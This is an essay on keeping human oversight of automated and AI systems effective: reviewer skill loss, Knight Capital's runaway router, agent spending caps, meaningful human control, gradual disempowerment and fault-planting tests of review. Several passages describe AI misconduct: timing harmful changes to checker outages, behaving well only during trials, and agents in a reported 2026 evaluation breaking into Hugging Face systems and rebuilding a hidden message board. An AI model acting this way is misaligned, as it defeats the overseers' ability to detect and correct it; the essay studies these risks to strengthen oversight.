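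He also argues that people react too slowly to supervise a fast system. This is true of a person who watches each action, but it has little to do with whether anyone can foresee a system's abilities. Automatic stops have also made up for slow human reactions since Toyoda's loom, though only for faults someone had thought to detect.

To detect a dangerous ability after it appears but before it does harm, developers need tests that the model can't recognize or deliberately fail, and enough time to run them. That time is already getting shorter. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's models took about 11 months to improve their log-perplexity by 0.02, and in 2026 they took about seven weeks. A developer that needs a month to test each model used to have about ten months left before the next improvement of that size, and now has less than three weeks left.

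## Whether people keep the skill to check

Tests, audits and alerts all depend on someone who can recognize a problem. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to wear away this ability in the people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators the rare cases that the machine can't handle. The routine work had kept operators in practice, so they now face harder problems with less preparation.

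Operators can stay in practice by regularly doing the job by hand. If that isn't possible at their plant, they need a simulator, but as Bainbridge wrote, "unknown faults cannot be simulated." She concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. *AI and the ironies of automation*, by Friedrichsen, quotes her "final irony" that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training", because people rarely have to step in.

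### Three reasons a reviewer misses a bug

Suppose an engineer approves a change that makes a payment system refund some purchases twice. She may have missed the bug because she hadn't followed the last two months of changes, in which case an hour reading the change records would have helped. She may have had doubts but deferred to an AI reviewer that had already approved the change, which is automation bias. Hiding the AI's verdict until she had reached her own might have prevented this. Or she may no longer be able to spot this kind of bug, because she hasn't traced a payment through the code herself for two years. Then neither remedy would work, and she would need weeks or months of practice.

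A company can easily overlook its reviewers' loss of skill, because they still do well while AI helps them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models what happens when that help stops, which could occur if the AI checker goes offline or the work changes so much that the checker no longer covers it.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

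In their model, a reviewer's ability to tell bad work from good depends on three sources of evidence, which add up:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

The quantity d′ (pronounced "d prime") is a standard measure of how well someone can separate two kinds of case. If reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of good work, the share of errors they detect is:

detection = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

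Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. Basic evidence, such as an elementary test, contributes 0.25. A weak checker adds 2.25, and a strong one adds 16.

Suppose a company's reviewers have 5.12 units of skill. With the weak checker, this skill raises detection from 47% to 87%. With the strong checker, it raises detection only from 99.1% to 99.9%. The skill costs the same to maintain in both cases, but it prevents far fewer errors while the strong checker works, so the company has less reason to pay for it.

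Gan and Gan calculated how much practice and training a company would choose with each checker to minimize its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. They then simulated a breakdown after a long period without one.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
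| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In this example, the company with the best checker catches the most errors on ordinary days and the fewest when the checker fails. It pays for all the harm its errors cause and knows that its staff are losing skill, so carelessness doesn't explain the loss of skill. Including breakdowns, it misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weakest checker.

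These results come from a model whose numbers Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They assumed that reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period without practice or training, and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The result also depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. If a better tool instead made expert judgment more valuable, for example by raising harder questions for people to settle, the company might invest more in its experts.

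The long-run average is also misleading if errors don't arrive at random. An AI system trying to get a harmful change past its overseers would do best to wait for a breakdown, when the company with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors.

A company could guard against this by requiring that its staff can detect at least half of all errors without the checker. In the model, this adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers and raises them by about 15% with the best one. Reviewers could also be more suspicious during a breakdown. If they wrongly flagged 20% of good work instead of 5%, the company with the best checker would detect 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%.

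### How much skill to hold in reserve

If a company waits until the checker fails to retrain its staff, people will have to make decisions before the training helps. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to do the job adequately, lose 10% of their skill each period, and first benefit from new training four periods after the breakdown. They have to make four decisions before then, one at the breakdown and one after each of the next three periods.

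The reviewers make the first decision before they have lost any more skill, so by the fourth they have gone through three losses, not four. If *K* is their skill at the start, the company needs:

*K* × 0.9³ ≥ 1, so *K* ≥ 1 / 0.729 = 1.372

| Skill at each decision | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Starting at 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

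The company therefore needs 37% more skill than the job requires on the day of the breakdown. A team that needs to detect at least 50% of errors throughout would have to start at about 60%. A team that started at 50% would detect 41% by the fourth decision.

The reserve grows quickly as training gets slower. If training took 12 periods to help, the company would need 3.19 times the required skill. It would need less if trainees were already due to finish during the breakdown, or if reviewing by hand restored some of the lost skill. The 10% loss is also an assumption, and nobody has measured the figure for most kinds of AI review.

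### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to help detect adenomas. They compared colonoscopies doctors performed before the system arrived with those they later performed without it.

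*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before AI arrived. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

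But the researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, for example, they would have found fewer in the patients they examined without it. The doctors may also have put less effort into colonoscopies without AI while keeping the ability to do them well.

A later trial didn't find a similar decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The team counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

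| Colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. This is only partly reassuring, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

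The two studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a company whose checker failed would have a problem mainly in the first days or weeks, which is also when the gap in Gan and Gan's model is largest.

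Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, although the doctors were also gaining experience in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. A lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven.

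### Pilots keep their hands but lose the thread

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on automation could mostly still control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is a bad sign for people who review AI output, because their work is almost all thinking. A review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) also found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

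Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent flying predicted the precision of a hand-flown approach better than total flight experience did. If the same holds for code review, an engineer with 20 years' experience may be poorly prepared to take over from an AI checker after two years of approving its verdicts.

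In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. But three years later, Gan and Gan note, government auditors found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots were flying by hand.

### Learning with AI help

New reviewers have to acquire the skill while AI is already doing much of the work, whereas doctors and pilots had it before automation arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning by giving 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas, all of which a reviewer needs to do.

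Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the problem wasn't limited to beginners.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Programmers who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged 24% to 39%, depending on the pattern of use. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code, averaged 65% to 86%. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

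The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it couldn't show whether the gap would last. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students took a similar quiz twice. Those who had used AI scored 41% at first and 39% two days later, while the others scored 53% and 52%. Both groups forgot very little, so the AI users' lower scores came from having learned less.

AI assistance doesn't always weaken people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high school students. Those who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who had practiced without a chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did about as well as the group without one. In another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant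 raised people's later unaided scores. A company could therefore use AI to train its future reviewers, but an assistant designed to finish the work as fast as possible would probably train them poorly.

### Where future reviewers come from

Experienced reviewers usually started out doing simpler work, which is now the easiest to automate. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff, according to the company's study as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now care more about judgment and autonomy, and less about technical expertise.

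These figures are shares of a company that tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, a department of 100 with 21 juniors would now have 300 people, 42 of them junior. Anthropic may therefore be training more juniors than before, even though they make up a smaller share of the company. The figures alone don't show that AI caused the change, but in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

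There are signs of the same trend elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports a Stanford study that found employment of early-career workers in the US jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Hochstein points out that if the software industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones.

A shortage of skilled reviewers could take years to become visible. Suppose a company has 100 senior reviewers, a tenth of them leave each year, and it takes five years to train a replacement. If the company stops hiring trainees today, those already in training will fill every vacancy for the next five years. After that, the number of reviewers falls by 10% a year, to 59 by the end of the tenth year. Even if the company hired new trainees as soon as it noticed the first unfilled vacancy, they would take another five years to train.

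A single company could hire experienced people from its rivals instead of training its own, but a whole industry can't meet its needs this way. Each company also has a reason to let others do the training, since a newly trained reviewer can leave for a competitor.

The best counterargument is that junior work was never a very efficient way to learn. Much of it is repetitive, and serious faults are rare. A reviewer who reads 2,500 changes a year, with one serious fault in every 500, sees five. An instructor could plant 20 in a training exercise, which is four years' worth, and explain each one afterwards. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), which found that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills.

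This makes it plausible that companies can replace much of the lost junior work, since they can preserve the skill without preserving every old task. But Bainbridge's objection still applies, because an instructor can only plant faults that someone has thought of. Ordinary work also teaches people what is normal at a particular company, which helps them notice when something is odd. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that no study has yet tested such a training path for software developers over a whole career.

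Companies would also have to pay for the training. Trainees used to offset part of that cost by doing useful work, such as fixing simple bugs, but a simulation produces nothing to sell. Some companies instead try to preserve the learning within ordinary work. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, according to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026).

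### Minimum practice for reviewers

In some jobs, regulators don't leave practice to the employer. US airline pilots can't serve on a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the past 90 days. The rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter:

- To keep an active license, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter.
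- An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the job under supervision before returning.
- Every operator must pass an operating test each year and practice certain abnormal events, in a simulator if necessary.

The test matters because someone can work 56 hours of quiet shifts without dealing with a fault. The pilots' rule has a similar weakness, since three landings reveal little about how well a pilot would cope if the navigation display failed en route.

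Gan and Gan suggest that organizations adopt the same three elements for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of checking without the AI, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine checking.

Practice would count only if reviewers judged real work before seeing the AI's verdict. If each of the ten engineers in the earlier software team did this for four hours a week, close to the reactor operators' minimum, it would take 40 of the 300 hours they have for review. Review would slow somewhat, but those hours would not all be lost, because the engineers would still be reviewing real changes. The company would also need to record the hours. Otherwise, like the FAA, it would be recommending practice without knowing whether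 anyone did it.

The test is harder to design. The company could plant errors in work that experts have already verified. It would also need to include plenty of sound work, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even with 100 cases of each kind, a reviewer who caught 50% of the errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. At 15 minutes a case, the test would take 50 hours. Ten reviewers could share the cases and spend five hours each, but the company would then learn only how good the team is on average.

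Nobody yet knows how many hours of practice a person who reviews AI work needs. Gan and Gan propose giving teams an AI checker in random order and testing everyone's unaided work before and after. The result would probably vary by type of work, and companies would have to update the planted errors as new models made new kinds of mistakes.

A company that can safely stop releasing changes until the checker is running again could avoid much of this expense, and may need no reserve of human skill for breakdowns. It would still need people who notice that the checker has failed and can stop the work.

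## From seeing a problem to being able to stop it

Noticing that a checker has failed only helps if someone can then stop the work. That person needs information, enough time, the authority to act, a working way to stop it, and an acceptable alternative to carrying on. Ofqual's advisers, for example, lacked the authority, and a stop button is not a working way to stop the software if it keeps running after someone presses the button.

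Stopping an automated system also requires an alternative to it, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. Suppose a hospital moves all its prescriptions to an automated system and lets most of its pharmacists go. If the system starts making mistakes, the managers can switch it off, but patients would then not get their medicine. The managers will probably leave it running and hope to fix it.

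### The time condition

People can prevent lasting harm only if they act soon enough:

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Suppose a severe udder infection does permanent damage after 12 hours. A farmer who sees the alert after six hours, examines the cow within another hour and treats her an hour later has four hours to spare. If the farmer reads the alerts only once a day, treatment may come too late, even if the sensor flagged the cow at once.

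Some processes run too fast for a person to intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which engineers control by setting strict limits in advance. In other cases, each minute of delay adds to the harm.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router made trades that nobody had requested, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

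The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Two years later, Knight moved the code that detected when an order was complete and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

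At 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of employees emails with an error that read "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of them. Fixing the fault before the open would have prevented any losses, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. They couldn't diagnose the problem because the account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the cause while the router kept sending orders. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

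The trading went on for about 45 minutes and cost Knight an average of $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. Employees could have done that without understanding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The router also carried at least 1% of all US share trading, so anyone who disconnected it over a false alarm would have had to justify a large interruption.

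Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's positions, which could have stopped the trading, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit within a second.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the markets. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether it could block erroneous orders in general.

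### Stopping first and judging later

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers so that they can halt trading without first taking time to decide whether a fall in prices is justified. In the United States, trading in all shares normally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. It pauses again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. The exchanges used the 7% pause four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

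But a trading halt prevents investors who urgently need cash from selling, and fear of a halt can make others sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had reason to rush to sell after the first pause, although Chinese shares might have fallen sharply anyway.

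A breaker also responds only to what it measures. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the market as a whole barely moved because Knight was buying some shares and selling others. A breaker on Knight's own router would have worked much better.

Suppose such a breaker had limited the loss to one minute's worth, or $10 million, and each false halt cost the firm $200,000 in lost business. The breaker would have saved $450 million, enough to cover 2,000 false halts for each real one. A firm rarely knows these figures beforehand. If false halts were frequent, employees might also learn to restart the router without looking for a fault, just as the gas plant's operators learned to ignore alarms.

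### What holds when nobody is watching an agent

AI agents are most useful when people don't have to watch each step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that safety then depends on the software around the agent, which determines what it may touch and when it must stop. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox.

Suppose a retailer's agent normally issues ten refunds an hour. One night a fault makes it issue one every second for eight hours, each for $100 or the most its permissions allow. The loss depends on which safeguard the company has installed:

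| Safeguard | Loss by morning |
|---|---|
| None | $2,880,000 |
| New agents can refund at most $20 at a time | $576,000 |
| Total refunds capped at $5,000 in any 24 hours | $5,000 |
| Agent stops after 30 refunds in an hour | $3,000 |
| Bank holds each refund for 24 hours | Nothing, if someone cancels them in time |

Because the cap is set in advance, it guarantees a maximum loss even if everyone is asleep, provided that the agent can't change it. The company should therefore have its bank or payment provider enforce it. Capping each agent isn't enough, because 20 faulty agents could still lose $100,000 between them. Knight had the same weakness, with limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm. A cap on money also doesn't stop refunds from going to the wrong customers.

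The stopping rule reacts to a change in behavior, so it can halt the agent well before the cap. The rule would miss a fault that left the number of refunds normal.

Holding the refunds makes them reversible, which extends the time before harm becomes permanent from seconds to a day. People still have to find the fault within that day, and the company must be able to undo both the action and its consequences. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't recall a release that others have already copied, and restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email. They recommend stronger checks before actions whose effects nobody can repair.

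The $20 limit is an example of staged permissions. The agent might start by drafting refunds, then issue small ones, then larger ones, so that its early mistakes are cheap. But a long run of error-free small refunds is evidence only about small refunds. An agent that behaves better during a trial than it does afterwards could also earn permissions it shouldn't have.

Permissions tend to widen over time, as users accept defaults and software keeps old approvals. Shi and DiFranzo call this "autonomy creep" and suggest permissions that expire. They also want permissions to specify which people an agent may affect. Access to a shared calendar, for example, shouldn't let an agent cancel a colleague's meeting.

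There is little public information about these safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described records of its activity. Only six clearly described a check placed before a consequential action, and only two described a way to undo or repair one. This suggests that outsiders can learn much more about what agents do than about how anyone would stop them. But a single researcher classified the documents, and many of the papers had other purposes, so the count doesn't show that agents lack safeguards or that existing ones fail.

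Limits also can't replace human judgment everywhere. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits are enough on their own only if designers have defined every situation in which they must apply. Engineers can do that for a fuel pump, but probably not for an agent that handles whatever its users ask.

### Whether anyone is really in control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people can be in control even when a limit stops an agent while everyone is asleep. Their theory grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many people wanted "meaningful human control" but disagreed about what it required. They propose two conditions for it.

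The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to respond differently if those reasons change. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Knight's router also failed this condition, because it kept trading after its customers had received all the shares they wanted.

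The reasons don't have to be the operator's. They can come from designers or lawmakers, so a well-designed limit can count as human control.

The second condition is tracing. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes the requirement that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it. That person may have made the important decisions long before the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink. At Knight, nobody knew that the old function was still active on the eighth server, so it is hard to name anyone who understood what the router could do that morning.

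These conditions require more than a person with a stop button, but they are hard to verify. Tracking depends on how a system would behave in untested situations. People can also disagree about whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control could still pursue bad goals.

An organization can fail both conditions and still have someone officially in charge. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how that person may take the blame after an accident for a system they could barely control, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

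One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it was losing water through a stuck valve. They had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter. Early news coverage still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

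Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her a job that required constant attention to a car that usually drove itself, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

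A reviewer who must approve 400 software changes a week but has time to read only 100 will approve most of them unread. If the company can blame the reviewer for whatever goes wrong, it bears less of the harm and has less reason to pay for proper checks. Appointing an overseer who lacks the power to stop problems, even to satisfy a legal duty, can therefore make a process less safe.

### When institutions no longer need people

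People could also lose control of institutions much larger than a company. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and each system does what its operators ask.

Their argument starts from the two ways people now keep institutions responsive. People do it deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people, and the deliberate methods weaken too. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor. If workers produced 60% of output, a strike by half of them would cut output by about 30%, but if they produced only 5%, the same strike would cut it by 2.5%.

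Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to today's "rentier states," which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. They also doubt that one institution could easily correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

More measurement wouldn't solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, which could give an early warning. But knowing these figures would give citizens no more power to change them, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

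The most direct objection is that people would still own things. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income they generate goes to their owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. People could also have AI systems invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy to share in its growth.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership doesn't guarantee lasting power, and cite the English landowners who lost ground to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 15%, after 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the total has fallen by five sixths. An AI adviser that earned the average return would keep the family's share from falling, so Davidson's objection is strong for people who already own a lot. But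 the poorer half of American households owns only 2% or 3% of the country's household wealth. Most people would need the government to redistribute income, and so would depend on politics.

People would also still have votes and laws. Davidson doubts that the leaders of governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He thinks a small group of people is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

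One reply is that formal power can outlast real power. British monarchs still approve every law, but none has refused one since 1708. The example also supports Davidson, because the monarchy lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone. But the disagreement matters less to an ordinary citizen, who would lose influence whether power passed to a few people or to no one.

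Davidson also asks why handing decisions to AI should be bad if the AI serves people well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can hand over decisions and still keep control, as long as the systems keep responding to human reasons and some people still understand them. The danger is that the systems could stop responding to those reasons after people had lost the means to correct them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

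People might resist long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for describing how losses of influence reinforce one another while neglecting the conflict those losses would provoke. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and why competition between companies and countries might defeat them. Jedlička's argument is only partly reassuring, because the less predictable futures he expects could include major social conflict.

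Davidson thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Under the time condition, however, they would have to act while institutions still needed them, which could be well before most people felt any harm. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI use, recommends passing such taxes before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments give their citizens many benefits but little political power. Norway is better evidence for acting early. It was already a well-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money since.

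## Testing whether oversight works

A company can have spending limits, stop buttons and trained reviewers without knowing whether they would catch a serious fault. The most direct way to find out is to plant some faults and see which ones get caught.

Some airport X-ray machines already test screeners by inserting a picture of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag and recording whether the screener reports it. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had processed every investigator, so their coverage was 100%, but they caught only 4% of the threats.

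### Planting faults in ordinary work

Suppose the software company from the earlier examples wants to test its review process. Someone outside the review team prepares 20 faulty changes, such as one that refunds a purchase twice, and slips them into the ordinary queue at random times over three months. Reviewers know that the company runs such tests, but not when. A separate block keeps the planted changes from reaching customers even if everyone approves them. The tester records how far each one gets:

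| Stage | Planted faults, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reached a human reviewer | 19 |
| Reviewer noticed a problem | 18 |
| Reviewer diagnosed it correctly | 15 |
| Someone stopped the change before release | 12 |

Reviewers noticed 90% of the faults, but the company stopped only 60% of them in time. A classifier had rated one change as low-risk, so no person saw it. Reviewers misdiagnosed three others, and three more would have gone out while an engineer looked for someone with the authority to block them.

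The tester also records how long each step takes. The share of faults stopped before the deadline counts the two that nobody noticed as failures. An average detection time would be misleading because it would leave them out.

Tests of oversight should score detection and response separately, as a 2026 incident at OpenAI shows. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes the warnings that preceded the breach. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's security staff discovered that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the fault they had found, the evaluations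 resumed, and the agents then set up another message board. The people deciding whether to restart the evaluations lacked evidence that security staff already had.

### How much 18 out of 20 proves

If reviewers notice 18 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their miss rate is 10%. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, a statistician asks how high it could be before two or fewer misses became very unlikely. With a true miss rate of *m*, the chance of two or fewer misses in 20 is:

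(1 − *m*)²⁰ + 20*m*(1 − *m*)¹⁹ + 190*m*²(1 − *m*)¹⁸

The probability of two or fewer misses falls to 2.5% when the miss rate, *m*, is 31.7%. A similar calculation for two or more misses gives a lower limit of 1.2%. The 95% confidence interval for *m* therefore runs from about 1% to 32%, so the reviewers might miss almost none of the faults or almost a third of them.

| Planted faults | Noticed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
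|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1% to 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 5% to 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 8% to 13% |

Small tests are also poor at detecting change. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 faults in one quarter and 15 of 20 in the next, a difference at least that large would arise about 40% of the time even if nothing had changed. But a small test can expose very bad oversight. For the airport screeners, 70 attempts were enough to put the miss rate between 88% and 99%.

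The company can't simply plant many more faults. It handles about 5,200 changes a quarter, so 500 planted faults would make up almost a tenth of the queue, and reviewers would start to expect them and look harder than usual. Planting 20 a quarter and combining the results over a few years would disturb the work less, but the agents would have changed by then.

The test can also help estimate how many real faults remain. If the reviewers found 45 real faults in the same three months and catch 90% of such faults, there were about 50 in total, and they missed five. Given the interval for the miss rate, they could have missed from one to 21. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If agents make subtler mistakes than the tester can think of, the true number missed is higher.

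An AI reviewer might recognize a planted fault as a test. The tester should therefore copy the style and history of real changes, and check whether an AI model can tell the planted faults from real changes. The company also needs to count false alarms on sound work.

### What activity counts leave out

Most organizations already count approvals, review hours and logged actions. These counts are easy to collect and can show that nobody is checking, but they don't measure how well reviewers catch faults. Two teams could each approve 400 changes a week, spend 360 hours on review and log every action, while one catches 18 of 20 planted faults and the other catches five. The worse team might even record more approvals, because people who don't read the changes can approve them faster.

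Chan and colleagues propose several measures for AI companies that go beyond such counts. Five of them bear directly on oversight:

| What the company tracks | How | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Survey staff when they launch a training run or release a model | Staff may understate AI's role, and the answers don't show whether the decision was good |
| Researchers' time | Software sorts on-screen activity into categories such as coding and reviewing AI output | Mental effort, and whether the review found anything |
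| Defects that escape review | Trace faults in a random sample of AI-produced work and record who had reviewed it | Faults that nobody has found yet |
| Attempts at subversion | Count cases in which an AI system sabotaged work or hid misbehavior | Attempts that succeeded in staying hidden |
| Permissions | List what AI systems may do with and without human approval | Whether the software enforces the list and whether anyone reads what they approve |

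The third measure comes closest to testing oversight in real use, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort. It could still mislead a company that sends its riskiest changes to human reviewers. Those changes may have more defects than the rest even after careful review, which would make human review look harmful. Randomly assigning some changes of similar risk to different levels of review would give a fairer comparison. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, so AI-written work could look cleaner than it is.

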